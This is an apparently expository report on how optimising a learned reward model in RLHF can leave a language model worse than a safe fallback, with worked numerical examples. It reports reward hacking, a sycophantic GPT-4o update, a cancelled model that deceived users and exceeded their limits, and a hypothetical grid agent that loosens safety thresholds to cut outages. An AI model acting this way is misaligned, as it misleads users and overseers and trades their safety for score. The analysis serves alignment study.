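# When fine-tuning on a learned reward model leaves a policy worse than a safe fallback

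## Reward-model fine-tuning and the fallback it is measured against

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score answers, and the language model then trains to produce answers that score highly. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, describe the method as central to the development of systems such as InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. Lambert (2025), in a textbook with the same title, describes how the field has since grown from that core into the broad set of techniques called post-training.

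The reward model's scores are estimates, and some are wrong. Fine-tuning makes highly scored answers more common even when they don't deserve their scores, so the model's answers can get worse while its scores improve. How much this matters depends on the fallback, which is what the developer could have used instead: the model before this training, the version users already have, or a plain refusal. The developer may still have gained from training an imperfect model, but if it is worse than the fallback, it would have been better not to deploy it.

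### From comparisons to a fine-tuned policy

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The model is therefore a policy, written π, which gives each possible answer y to a prompt x a probability π(y|x). Liu and colleagues note that many RLHF methods treat prompts as independent of one another. The whole answer then counts as a single action, and x can be dropped from the notation when considering only one prompt.

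Before using a reward model, developers train the model on a large body of text and then on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers to imitate. This second stage, supervised fine-tuning, is limited because good demonstrations are expensive and qualities such as tone or harmlessness often have no single correct answer to copy. People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. The initial policy, π0, is the model at the start of reward-model fine-tuning, and π0(y) is the probability it assigns to answer y.

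Next come the comparisons. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change, so the user should check. The annotator preferred the second. To turn such choices into scores, the usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

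P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a response whose reward is one unit higher has about a 73% chance. Developers build the reward model from a pretrained language model by replacing its final layer with one that outputs a single number. They then train the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Its output is the learned reward, r̂(y).

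The true reward, r(y), is how good the answer is by the standard the designers care about. Usually nobody can observe it in full. The reward error is e(y) = r̂(y) − r(y), which is positive when the reward model overrates the answer. Errors have at least two sources. A reward model trained on a limited number of comparisons will misjudge answers unlike those in its training data. Annotators can also prefer the wrong answer, in which case more data of the same kind will make the reward model fit their mistake more precisely.

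Preference comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so adding ten points to every score changes none of the predicted choices, as Liu and colleagues point out. A learned reward of zero therefore has no meaning by itself. To learn whether a policy beats refusing, the developer needs refusals scored on the same scale as the other answers. If annotators never compared a refusal with anything, the reward model's estimate of the gap is an extrapolation from other comparisons.

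The language model is then trained against the learned reward r̂. The true value of a policy is the average true reward of its answers, V(π) = Σ π(y) r(y), and its learned value is the same average of the learned reward, V̂(π) = Σ π(y) r̂(y). (With many prompts, both also average over prompts.) Training raises V̂ in the hope that V will rise too. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) states this premise before examining when it fails. The paper also applies it to unit tests for code and answer-checkers for mathematics, which are likewise imperfect stand-ins for the true reward.

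The standard training method is policy gradient. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the policy's current average, so under the learned reward it is Â(y) = r̂(y) − V̂(π). Policy gradient shifts probability towards answers with positive advantage. In the simplest case each answer has its own adjustable number, a logit, and its probability is the exponential of that number divided by the sum of the exponentials for all answers. Shang and colleagues show that each logit then changes at the rate

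π(y) × Â(y).

An answer's probability rises quickly when the answer both scores above average and is already one the policy gives often. Practical algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) use sampled answers to estimate the direction in which to change the policy, and limit the size of each step.

Many developers add a charge for moving away from the initial policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the reason plainly: a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The objective becomes

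V̂(π) − β KL(π‖π0), where KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π0(y)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π assigns high probability to answers that were rare under π0. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty, and a smaller β lets π move further from π0. In practice, developers estimate the penalty token by token from the difference between the two models' log-probabilities, while the reward model usually gives a single score at the end of the answer. The penalty does not measure whether a departure from π0 was good.

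Chi-squared divergence, Σ π(y)²/π0(y) − 1, also measures distance from the initial policy, but it penalizes making rare answers common more heavily. Best-of-N draws N answers from π0 and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, without changing the model's weights. Coverage describes how well the reward model's training data represent the answers the fine-tuned policy gives, which may be quite unlike those π0 gave. Pessimism means scoring an answer by a low estimate of its reward that allows for the reward model's uncertainty, which makes it harder for unfamiliar answers to score highly.

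### One prompt, three answers

A small example can show most of what can go wrong. A model receives a single prompt, such as a question about taking two medicines together, and it can refuse, give a correct and useful answer, or give a confident, fluent answer that is dangerously wrong. The reward model gives the dangerous answer the highest score.

| Answer | Initial probability | True reward r | Learned reward r̂ | Error e |
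|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.9 − p | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good answer | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad answer | p | −1 | 1 | 2 |

The reward model is exactly right about two answers and badly wrong about the third. The initial probability of the bad answer, p, is left open because the results depend heavily on it. The fallback is always to refuse, which is assumed to be worth 0. In practice, a refusal can do harm, for instance to someone who urgently needed the information, and the fallback's value would then be negative and easier to beat.

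The initial policy has true value 0.1 × 0.5 − p = 0.05 − p and learned value 0.05 + p. It is better than refusing only when p is below 0.05. The best policy always gives the good answer and has true value 0.5. The policy with the highest learned value always gives the bad answer and has learned value 1 and true value −1.

When p = 0.01, the initial policy has true value 0.04 and learned value 0.06, and the learned advantages are −0.06 for the refusal, 0.44 for the good answer and 0.94 for the bad one. A developer who checked the reward model against the initial policy's answers would find it wrong on about one in a hundred. A policy that always gives the bad answer has a KL divergence of about 4.6 from π0, twice the 2.3 or so of a policy that always gives the good answer. The chi-squared divergences are 99 and 9, so by that measure the bad policy is 11 times as far from π0.

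### What a developer can fall back on

The initial policy is the natural reference for measuring what fine-tuning changed, since everything else about the model is the same. It is also the reference in the usual KL penalty. But it is often a checkpoint that no user has used, and a developer might not restore it when something goes wrong.

When a company updates a deployed model, the fallback is the previous release, which users would otherwise still have. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, using reinforcement learning that included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), most pre-launch tests had looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed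 to like it, though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. Three days after completing the rollout, OpenAI began returning all traffic to the earlier GPT-4o. That decision rested on a comparison with the earlier release, so the episode is evidence that the update was worse than its fallback. It leaves open whether the update was also worse than the supervised fine-tuned model from which OpenAI starts each round of reinforcement learning, because OpenAI's account does not compare the two.

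A new model can also be better than an earlier release in some ways and worse in others. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become better at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits and at reporting truthfully what it had done, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which drew on Wall Street Journal reporting. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that internal tests found more deception than in earlier models. Using a single true reward r assumes that someone has already decided how to weigh such gains against such losses, as OpenAI did when it cancelled the launch. Neither report attributes the regression to a reward model, and OpenAI was still looking for the cause.

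The last kind of fallback is a fixed safe action, such as refusing or handing the matter to a person. Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker use an equivalent in reinforcement learning for control, where they constrain the harm a learned policy causes relative to a "default, safe policy". Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment theorist, developed the hand-over version in her work on delegative reinforcement learning, announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2019). The learner may occasionally pass an action to an outside advisor, which lets her prove a performance guarantee even in environments with traps. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) cites a later proposal by Kosoy to use an agent that always delegates to the human as the baseline. Any agent can match that baseline by always delegating, so the useful measure is how far an agent exceeds it. The baseline also depends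 on the advisor, since delegating to a pharmacist is worth more than delegating to whoever is nearby.

Deployed systems already combine these options prompt by prompt. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that when automated checks flag a risky cybersecurity request, the conversation may switch from Claude Opus 5 to the older, less capable Opus 4.8, while attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning are blocked outright. The switch is meant to limit misuse of a more capable model, so it is not evidence about whether training made Opus 5 worse. But it shows that the fallback can differ from one prompt to the next. A policy with a higher true value than the fallback on average over all prompts may still be much worse than the fallback on some of them.

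A trained policy can pass one of these comparisons and fail another. With p = 0.01, suppose fine-tuning produces a policy that refuses 78% of the time, gives the good answer 16% of the time and gives the bad one 6% of the time. Fine-tuning has raised the learned value from 0.06 to 0.14 but lowered the true value from 0.04 to 0.02. The new policy is therefore worse than the initial policy but still better than always refusing. If the previous release refused 85% of the time and otherwise gave the good answer, its true value was 0.075, so the new policy is also worse than that release.

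The reverse happens when the initial policy is poor. With p = 0.2, that policy is worth −0.15. Suppose training moves a quarter of all probability from refusals to the good answer and leaves the probability of the bad answer unchanged, though policy gradient may not do this in practice. The true value rises to −0.025, which is better than the initial policy but still worse than refusing every time.

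Writing F for the fallback's true value, the two comparisons fit together as

V(π) − F = [V(π) − V(π0)] + [V(π0) − F].

The second bracket is the margin by which π0 beats the fallback before training. With refusal as the fallback, the margin is 0.04 at p = 0.01, so training can make the policy up to 0.04 worse before it falls below refusing. At p = 0.2 the margin is −0.15, so training must improve the policy by at least 0.15 to match refusing. A guarantee that the trained policy never falls below π0 therefore ensures that it is no worse than the fallback only when the margin is zero or positive.

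### Four verdicts on a trained policy

A policy can be worse than optimal, worse than the initial policy, worse than the fallback, or catastrophic. Much of reinforcement-learning theory considers only whether a policy is worse than optimal. Its usual measure is regret, the difference between the best achievable value and the policy's true value.

Marklund and colleagues object that regret cannot separate harm from mere imperfection, because a policy can fall well short of the best and still leave people better off. In the three-answer example, the policy worth 0.02 has a regret of 0.48, which is large on a task whose best value is 0.5, yet it beats refusing. If the good answer were worth only 0.3, a policy with the same regret would be worth −0.18 and would do harm. Some theorists normalise regret by dividing it by the difference in value between the best and worst policies, but the result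 still does not show where harm begins. In the original example, normalised regret is 0.33 for always refusing and 0.32 for the trained policy.

A regret bound can still show that a method beats the fallback. Always refusing has regret 0.5 in the example, so a proof that a method's regret stays below 0.5 also proves that the method beats refusing. This inference depends on the fallback's value, which Marklund and colleagues find missing from theorems that report only distance from the optimum. The bound must also be lower than the fallback's regret, which is hard to achieve when the fallback is already good.

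Calling a fine-tuned policy worse than the initial policy is a judgment about the training. If learned value has gone up and true value has gone down, the result meets Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, which compares a policy with a chosen reference policy. Marklund and colleagues have two reservations about such comparisons. The reference policy may be very good, so a policy that falls below it may still be harmless. A single reference point also provides no scale, so policies slightly below it and far below it receive the same label.

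### Catastrophe as a distance below the baseline

Their own proposal uses two reference points. The first is baseline value, V∅, which is the value obtained, by the designers' true standard, when no agent is deployed and the world continues from its present state. Performance below V∅ is detrimental. If a new version of a chatbot were not deployed, people would mostly keep using the old one, so baseline value is similar to the previous-release fallback. For an agent meant to run the software of an energy grid, baseline value is the value of leaving the grid under its present human management.

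Being below the baseline is not yet catastrophic. A robot that knocks over a vase has done harm, and nobody would call it a catastrophe. Hence the second reference point, orthogonal value, V⊥, which is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. Formally it is a random trajectory of world states, statistically independent of the true reward, drawn from the simplest distribution there is, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can specify. Performance V is then η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

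V ≤ η V⊥ + (1 − η) V∅.

At η = 0 the condition requires only that V be at or below the baseline V∅, and at η = 1 it requires that V be no better than V⊥, the value of a world unrelated to human preferences. Rearranging the condition gives the degree of catastrophe as the share of the drop from V∅ to V⊥ that the agent has caused, (V∅ − V)/(V∅ − V⊥). The definition is meaningful only where V∅ is higher than V⊥. Marklund and colleagues expect this to hold in realistic settings, because human activity has shaped the present world to human purposes and people evolved to want what the world contains, such as oxygen.

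They calculate both values for a toy world, a 48-by-48 grid with wraparound edges. Reward is high near one randomly placed cell and low near another. Past human activity has left the state near the good cell, and with no agent present, further activity moves it one step closer four times out of five. Future rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. Baseline value is about 7.8, of which about 4.1 is what the present state would yield if nothing changed and about 3.7 comes from expected further improvement. Orthogonal value is exactly 0, because a trajectory chosen without knowledge of the two special cells is as likely to be near the bad one as near the good one.

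An agent that froze the state where it found it, destroying nothing, would collect 4.1 and so be about 0.47-catastrophic. The remaining 3.7, almost half of the scale in this world, is progress that people would otherwise have made. The definition leaves the choice of η to the user. A user who wants to reserve "catastrophic" for the destruction of what already exists would have to set η at about a half or higher here, and at a different level in another environment.

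The authors concede that no path through a grid looks like a catastrophe, so they use the computer game Minecraft to build intuition. In their example, a player has spent a long time building a city. A short program can destroy it by filling the world with random blocks or with nothing but air. Describing a desirable city takes a far longer program, and so does describing a city the designer detests, such as one made of giant spiders. Orthogonal value therefore lies well below the baseline and well above the worst case. They intend this because the usual worry about misaligned AI is that it pursues something else and wrecks human achievements as a by-product, not that it sets out to do the opposite of what people want. They call the argument informal, and it relies on common programming languages. One can construct a language in which the ideal city is the simplest thing to describe, but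 they set that case aside as pathological.

This scale replaced an earlier one that Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) used in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. The lower reference point there is the result of a highly capable agent optimising a goal unrelated to human preferences. The upper one is the best that an agent with no information could do, which they describe as useless but benign. They have since moved away from that kind of lower reference because it depends on an assumption about what such an agent would achieve in a given environment. The earlier paper also gives an example of a serious fall below baseline. An agent running the energy grid is rewarded for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when sensor readings cross a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. This reduces outages but increases the risk of a catastrophic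 blackout.

Applying the η scale to an actual fine-tuned language model would take care. The definition averages performance over the designer's uncertainty before the true preferences are specified, so it describes the design process rather than one finished model. The three-answer example is too small for the scale because its outcomes are single replies, none of which corresponds to a scrambled world. If we assigned such a world a value of, say, −1,000, and refusing a value of 0, a policy that always gave the bad answer would be 0.001-catastrophic. It would also be the worst policy available, yet receive a perfect score from the reward model.

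## Which reward errors lower true value

A reward model can misjudge thousands of answers and do no harm, or misjudge one and do a great deal. What matters is how its errors affect the comparison between the trained policy and the fallback. Write E(π) = Σ π(y) e(y) for the average reward error over the answers a policy gives. Since e = r̂ − r, the policy's true value is V(π) = V̂(π) − E(π). The same holds for the fallback policy, π_F, whose true value is F. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

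V(π) − F = [V̂(π) − V̂(π_F)] − [E(π) − E(π_F)].

The policy's gain in true value over the fallback equals its gain in learned reward minus the increase in average error, where error is learned reward minus true value. The policy is therefore worse than the fallback exactly when average error increases by more than average learned reward does. This follows from the definition of error, so it holds for every training method, provided that both policies are evaluated on the same prompts.

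In the medicines example, one policy refuses 78% of the time, gives the good answer 16% of the time and gives the bad answer 6% of the time. Its average error is 0.12, all from the bad answer.

| Compared with | Learned gain | Growth in average error | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy (p = 0.01) | 0.08 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Always refusing | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Previous release | 0.065 | 0.12 | −0.055 |

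Only the growth in error counts, so a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount is harmless. Wahi (2026) makes this point in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, where he calls E(π) the signed proxy gap. He also warns that the gap depends on the units of the reward. If r̂ were exactly 2r, each point of true gain would appear as two points of learned gain and one of error growth. A developer therefore has to compare error growth with the learned gain, because error growth by itself is not a warning sign.

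The developer sees only the learned gain directly, so estimating the error growth takes an independent measure of quality, such as expert review. Wahi describes a production system in which a prompt change raised an automated judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. The two measures have different scales, so the identity doesn't apply exactly, but nearly all of the apparent gain looks like error growth.

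Underrating a good answer can also lower true value. Suppose the reward model scored the good medical answer at −0.5 and the other two correctly. With p = 0.01, moving from the initial policy to always refusing would raise learned value from −0.06 to 0 and lower true value from 0.04 to 0. Average error would rise from −0.10 to 0, even though the reward model overrates no answer.

That policy has dropped to the level of refusing but not below it, for a general reason. If no answer has a larger error than refusal, a policy's average error can't exceed refusal's, so any policy that outscores refusing is also truly better. A policy can outscore a fixed refusal and still be worse only if it gives answers that the reward model overrates relative to refusing.

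A cruder bound applies to any fallback. Fine-tuning can't raise the average error by more than the difference between the largest and smallest errors over all possible answers, so a learned gain bigger than that difference guarantees a true gain. In the medicines example, the difference is 2 and no policy has a learned value above 1, so the bound is useless. For a real reward model, nobody knows the largest error over all possible answers.

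*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses the same reward error but studies how much true value a model loses by training on the proxy instead of the true reward. Like regret, that loss doesn't show whether the model is better than its fallback.

### Nearly every reward model can mislead

An imperfect reward model would still be safe to optimise if raising learned value never lowered true value. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. Whether two reward functions are hackable therefore depends on which policies are considered.

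Their main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which is roughly a policy together with every small adjustment of its probabilities. On such a set, two reward functions are unhackable only in the trivial cases where one of them gives every policy the same value or both rank all the policies identically. The theorem covers the set of all stochastic policies. Narrowing that set to near-optimal policies, or to policies that almost always take one action, doesn't avoid the result, because those sets also contain open sets.

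Even with one prompt, a reward model can put every answer in the right order and still fail the condition. Suppose three answers have true rewards 0, 0.5 and 1 and learned rewards 0, 0.9 and 1. Always giving the middle answer has true value 0.5 and learned value 0.9. Giving the best answer 60% of the time and the worst 40% has true value 0.6 and learned value 0.6. Moving from the mixture to the middle answer therefore raises learned value and lowers true value. To rank all such mixtures correctly, the reward model must get the relative sizes of the gaps between answers right, which makes r̂ a rescaled and shifted copy of r.

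The argument depends on randomness. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must commit to a fixed set of rooms. If the robot can randomise, the proxy can rank a worse policy higher. Cleaning the attic and the kitchen has true value 2 and proxy value 1, while cleaning the attic and the bedroom with probability 0.6, and otherwise cleaning nothing, has an expected value of 1.2 on both measures.

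Although language models randomise their answers, a developer choosing among ten saved checkpoints is choosing from a finite set of policies. For finite sets, Skalse and colleagues prove that a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects this result by requiring, in the one-prompt case, that the policies' answer probabilities not all lie on a single line. The condition is needed because two linear functions on a line either increase in the same direction, and so rank the policies identically, or increase in opposite directions. Even with this correction, the theorem shows only that some suitable proxy exists, and gives no reason to think the developer's reward model is one.

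Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and so can't be safely optimised, and they recommend validating the resulting policies before deployment. The recommendation is sensible, but the conclusion goes further than their theorem, as they partly acknowledge when discussing limitations. A pair of true and proxy rewards can be hackable because of two policies that differ only slightly in true value, two policies that are both far above the fallback, or a policy that training would never find. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They also cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues built proxy rewards by hand and found reward hacking in five of nine settings, although by the theorem practically all nine should be hackable.

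*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves the main theorem a different way, using gradients. If the directions of steepest increase in the two values differ at a policy that gives every action some probability, some small change to that policy raises one value and lowers the other. If the directions coincide at every such policy, the two reward functions rank all policies identically. So a harmful direction nearly always exists from an initial policy that gives every answer some probability, but training follows one particular direction, which may be harmless.

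### The direction of the first step

The answer depends on the update rule. Consider one prompt and a softmax policy with a separate logit θ(y) for each answer. If the logits change at rates θ′(y), each probability changes at a rate of π(y) times the difference between θ′(y) and the average θ′ under the policy. The average comes off because raising all logits equally changes nothing. Multiplying by r(y) and summing over answers gives

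dV/dt = Σ π(y) A(y) θ′(y),

where A(y) = r(y) − V(π) is the true advantage. It remains to put in the rates.

For ordinary policy gradient, Shang and colleagues' rate is π(y) Â(y). Natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the answer probabilities rather than the logits, and its rate is Â(y), without the factor of π(y). According to *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), natural gradient on a softmax policy coincides with multiplicative weights, an older online-learning algorithm. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) gives the update, in which the new probability is proportional to the old one times exp(step size × advantage). In the limit of small steps, this becomes the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, in which a type's share of the population grows at a rate equal to that share times its fitness advantage. *Demonstrating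 Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes this link and describes ordinary gradient as a "warped" version of the same dynamics.

Substituting the two rates gives the first-step conditions:

- Natural gradient: dV/dt = Σ π(y) A(y) Â(y) = Cov(r, r̂), the covariance of true and learned reward under the current policy.
- Ordinary policy gradient: dV/dt = Σ π(y)² A(y) Â(y).

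A first step lowers true value when the relevant sum is negative. Deriving these conditions as a pair is original to this report, as are the medicines calculations, the other worked numbers (apart from the cleaning robot's room rewards) and the two earlier bounds on error growth. The update rules come from the works just named, and the covariance identity is standard. For example, *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) applies the identity to a fixed decision rule whose mix of inputs shifts towards those with high scores. In that setting too, the proxy value can rise while the true value falls, depending on the signs of two covariances.

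Under natural gradient, learned value rises at the rate Var(r̂), the variance of the learned reward, and average error grows at the rate Cov(e, r̂). True value is learned value minus average error, so it falls when Cov(e, r̂) is larger than Var(r̂). This means that across the current policy's answers, each extra point of learned reward comes with more than one extra point of overrating, on average. Errors that are unrelated to the learned reward don't make true value fall, even if they are large.

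Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, splits the learned reward into true quality r, with weight α, and a spurious feature s, such as a confident tone, with weight 1 − α. The covariance between the learned reward and true quality is then α Var(r) + (1 − α) Cov(r, s). If confidence is uncorrelated with quality under the current policy, the first natural-gradient step still helps for any positive α. It does harm only if confident answers tend to be worse by enough to outweigh the α Var(r) term. This result does not carry over to ordinary policy gradient, which weights answers by their squared probabilities, so the weighted sum can be positive or negative even when the covariance is zero.

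### Where the two rules disagree

In the medicines example, the covariance is 0.0225 − p + p², where p is the initial probability of the bad answer. It becomes negative when p exceeds about 0.023. Under ordinary policy gradient, the threshold is about 0.048. Between the two thresholds, with the same reward model and initial policy, the first step raises true value under ordinary policy gradient but lowers it under the other rule. The table shows the case p = 0.03.

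| Answer | Probability | True advantage | Learned advantage | Natural-gradient term | Ordinary-gradient term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.87 | −0.02 | −0.08 | +0.0014 | +0.0012 |
| Good answer | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.42 | +0.0202 | +0.0020 |
| Bad answer | 0.03 | −1.02 | 0.92 | −0.0282 | −0.0008 |
| Total | 1.00 | | | −0.0066 | +0.0024 |

Each ordinary-gradient term is the natural-gradient term multiplied once more by the answer's probability. That shrinks the bad answer's contribution by a factor of 33 and the good answer's by only 10. (The totals' signs can be compared across rules. Their sizes can't, because a unit of training time means something different under each.)

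It would be easy to conclude that ordinary policy gradient is the safer rule. It does protect against errors on rare answers, at least at first, but it is more exposed to errors on common ones. Take three answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, true rewards 0.1, 0.2 and −0.5, and learned rewards −0.3, 0.8 and 0.1. Both averages are zero, so the rewards are also the advantages. The covariance is

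0.6 × (−0.03) + 0.2 × 0.16 + 0.2 × (−0.05) = +0.004,

while the ordinary policy-gradient rate is

0.36 × (−0.03) + 0.04 × 0.16 + 0.04 × (−0.05) = −0.0064.

This time natural gradient raises true value and ordinary policy gradient lowers it. The reward model underrates the most common answer, which is slightly better than average, so both rules take probability away from it. This raises true value only if at least 86% of that probability goes to the best answer. Natural gradient sends about 89% to the best answer and 11% to the worst. Ordinary policy gradient sends about 72% to the best and 28% to the worst, because when a common answer's logit falls, the others gain partly in proportion to how common they already are.

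Real training matches neither rule exactly. In Shang and colleagues' general formula, answers can share features, in which case an update that favours one answer also moves the logits of similar ones. A language model's answers share almost all their parameters, so the conditions are more useful for explaining how a step goes wrong than for predicting whether a particular step will.

With many prompts, the sums average over prompts, and the advantages must be measured within each prompt. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) derives a similar first-order estimate, the prompt-averaged product of proxy and true advantages, and cautions that correlations between raw rewards can be biased when one reward model systematically favours certain groups. A correlation pooled across prompts can be badly misleading. Suppose an easy prompt has two equally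 likely answers with true rewards 10 and 9 and learned rewards 9 and 10, and a hard prompt has two with true rewards 1 and 0 and learned rewards 0 and 1. The correlation over all four answers is 0.98. But the reward model ranks the answers to each prompt backwards, so training on it lowers true value on both prompts, and the policy can't compensate by choosing easier ones.

### After the first step

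Both conditions depend on the current policy's probabilities, which change during training. With p = 0.01, the first step in the medicines example raises true value under either rule. Continued natural-gradient training would raise true value from 0.04 to a peak of about 0.053, where the bad answer has a probability of about 4% and the covariance is zero. True value would then fall below its initial level once the bad answer's probability passes about 9%, fall below the value of refusing at about 15%, and end at −1. Ordinary policy gradient follows a different path that depends more on the initial probabilities.

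Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan built their definition of reward hacking around this pattern. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a base policy, then examines how optimisation affects the correlation. In its traffic simulation, a policy trained on the proxy makes cars stop indefinitely on motorway on-ramps, which human drivers hardly ever do. The proxy was a fair guide to ordinary driving but not to this behaviour. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition, calling such a proxy hackable if the policy that maximises it has lower true value than the reference policy, and describes this as less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition. It is also closer to a developer's concern, since it applies to a policy that training might actually produce. The medicines example at p = 0.01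 meets this definition, with a correlation of about 0.39 under the initial policy and a final true value of −1.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* reports a similar result in practice. Its proxy rewards correlated positively with expert rewards, so to first order, optimising the proxy should have improved the expert rewards. Updating the proxy during training made it agree with the experts again, but the model still quickly over-optimised against the updated version.

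A harmful first step doesn't guarantee a worse final policy either. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) study methods that select among sampled answers and describe four ways true reward can change as selection grows stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The medicines example illustrates the last pattern if we keep its learned rewards and its probabilities at p = 0.01, but make the middle-scoring answer dangerous, worth −1, and the top-scoring answer excellent, worth 1. The covariance is then about −0.035, so the first natural-gradient step lowers true value, yet the policy with the highest learned value also has the highest true value.

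## How initial probabilities decide which errors policy gradient acts on

The first-step conditions add up the effects of all answers at a single moment. To find out which errors end up mattering, we have to follow each answer separately throughout training. Shang and colleagues do this for a simplified model of fine-tuning with one prompt, a finite set of answers and exact gradients. Training moves in infinitesimal steps, so "time" is roughly the step size multiplied by the number of steps. All rewards lie between −1 and 1.

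### What moves an answer's logit

In this model each answer y has a list of numbers φ(y), called its feature vector. Its logit is the inner product of that vector with the adjustable parameters. The logit of y changes at the rate

π(y) Â(y) ‖φ(y)‖² + Σ π(z) Â(z) ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩,

where the sum runs over all the other answers z. The first term is the answer's own push. The second is the push it gets from the rest, which depends on how similar their features are, as measured by the inner product. If the feature vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, every answer in effect has a separate logit, and the rate is the familiar π(y) Â(y).

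The push on an answer's logit depends on the answer's own probability because the objective is an average over the answers the policy gives. A small increase in a rare answer's logit raises its probability by a small fraction of a small number, so the average hardly moves even if the answer scores high. In the medicines example with p = 0.01 and separate logits, the pushes are −0.053 for the refusal, +0.044 for the good answer and +0.009 for the bad one. The bad answer's advantage is twice the good answer's, but its push is about a fifth as strong.

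An answer that scores below the initial average has a negative advantage throughout training, because training on exact gradients never lowers the average learned reward. Its own contribution to the gradient therefore always lowers its logit, which can rise only if updates from similar, better-scoring answers raise it. Shang and colleagues call reward errors on such answers benign. If a dangerous answer should get −1 and the reward model gives it −0.3, the error makes little difference to a policy that already averages 0. The exception is an error on the best answer, since scoring it below the average drives the policy away from it.

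An answer's probability can rise even while its logit falls. If the medicines example had a fourth answer with probability 0.001 and a learned reward of 0.05, just under the average of 0.06, that answer's logit would initially fall by only about 0.00001 per unit of time, while the refusal's would fall by 0.053. The fourth answer would gain some of the probability that the refusal loses, and at first it would grow by about 4% per unit of time. It would decline once the good answer had become common.

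### Errors confined to improbable answers

The same equation suggests that a reward model's mistakes about very rare answers should hardly matter. Proposition 2 of Shang and colleagues makes this precise. Suppose the learned and true rewards differ only on a set of answers Z, by at most Δ, and no feature vector is longer than B. Train one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, from the same start, until time T. The two policies stay within a total variation distance of ε, meaning that they never differ by more than ε in the probability they give to any group of answers, provided that

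π0(Z) ≤ 2ε / (Δ exp(10B²T)).

With feature norm 1, a largest error of 2 and a tolerance of 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.05 × exp(−10T). The improbable set must have an initial probability below about 2 × 10⁻⁶ at T = 1 and below about 10⁻¹⁰ at T = 2. Each further unit of time divides this limit by about 22,000.

The 10 in the exponent comes from two worst cases. An advantage can't exceed 2 in size, so with B = 1 no logit moves faster than 2 per unit of time, and the total probability of Z can grow by a factor of at most e⁴. The errors in Z then make the two training runs diverge, and any gap between their parameters can widen by a factor of up to e⁶. Real runs need not come near either limit. With p = 0.01 in the medicines example, the guarantee holds only until time 0.16, which is very early in training, since the good answer doesn't reach a probability of one half until about time 13.

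The proposition compares two trained policies, but a fallback can be added to the comparison. Training on the true reward with exact gradients never lowers true value, so the correctly trained policy is at least as good as π0. True rewards in the medicines example span 1.5, so a policy within 0.05 of the correctly trained one can be at most 0.075 worse than π0. If the bad answer is extremely rare, π0 beats refusing by about 0.05. A tolerance of 0.05 therefore doesn't ensure that the trained policy beats refusing, even when the condition holds. A tolerance of 0.033 would, but it would cut the permitted probability by a third.

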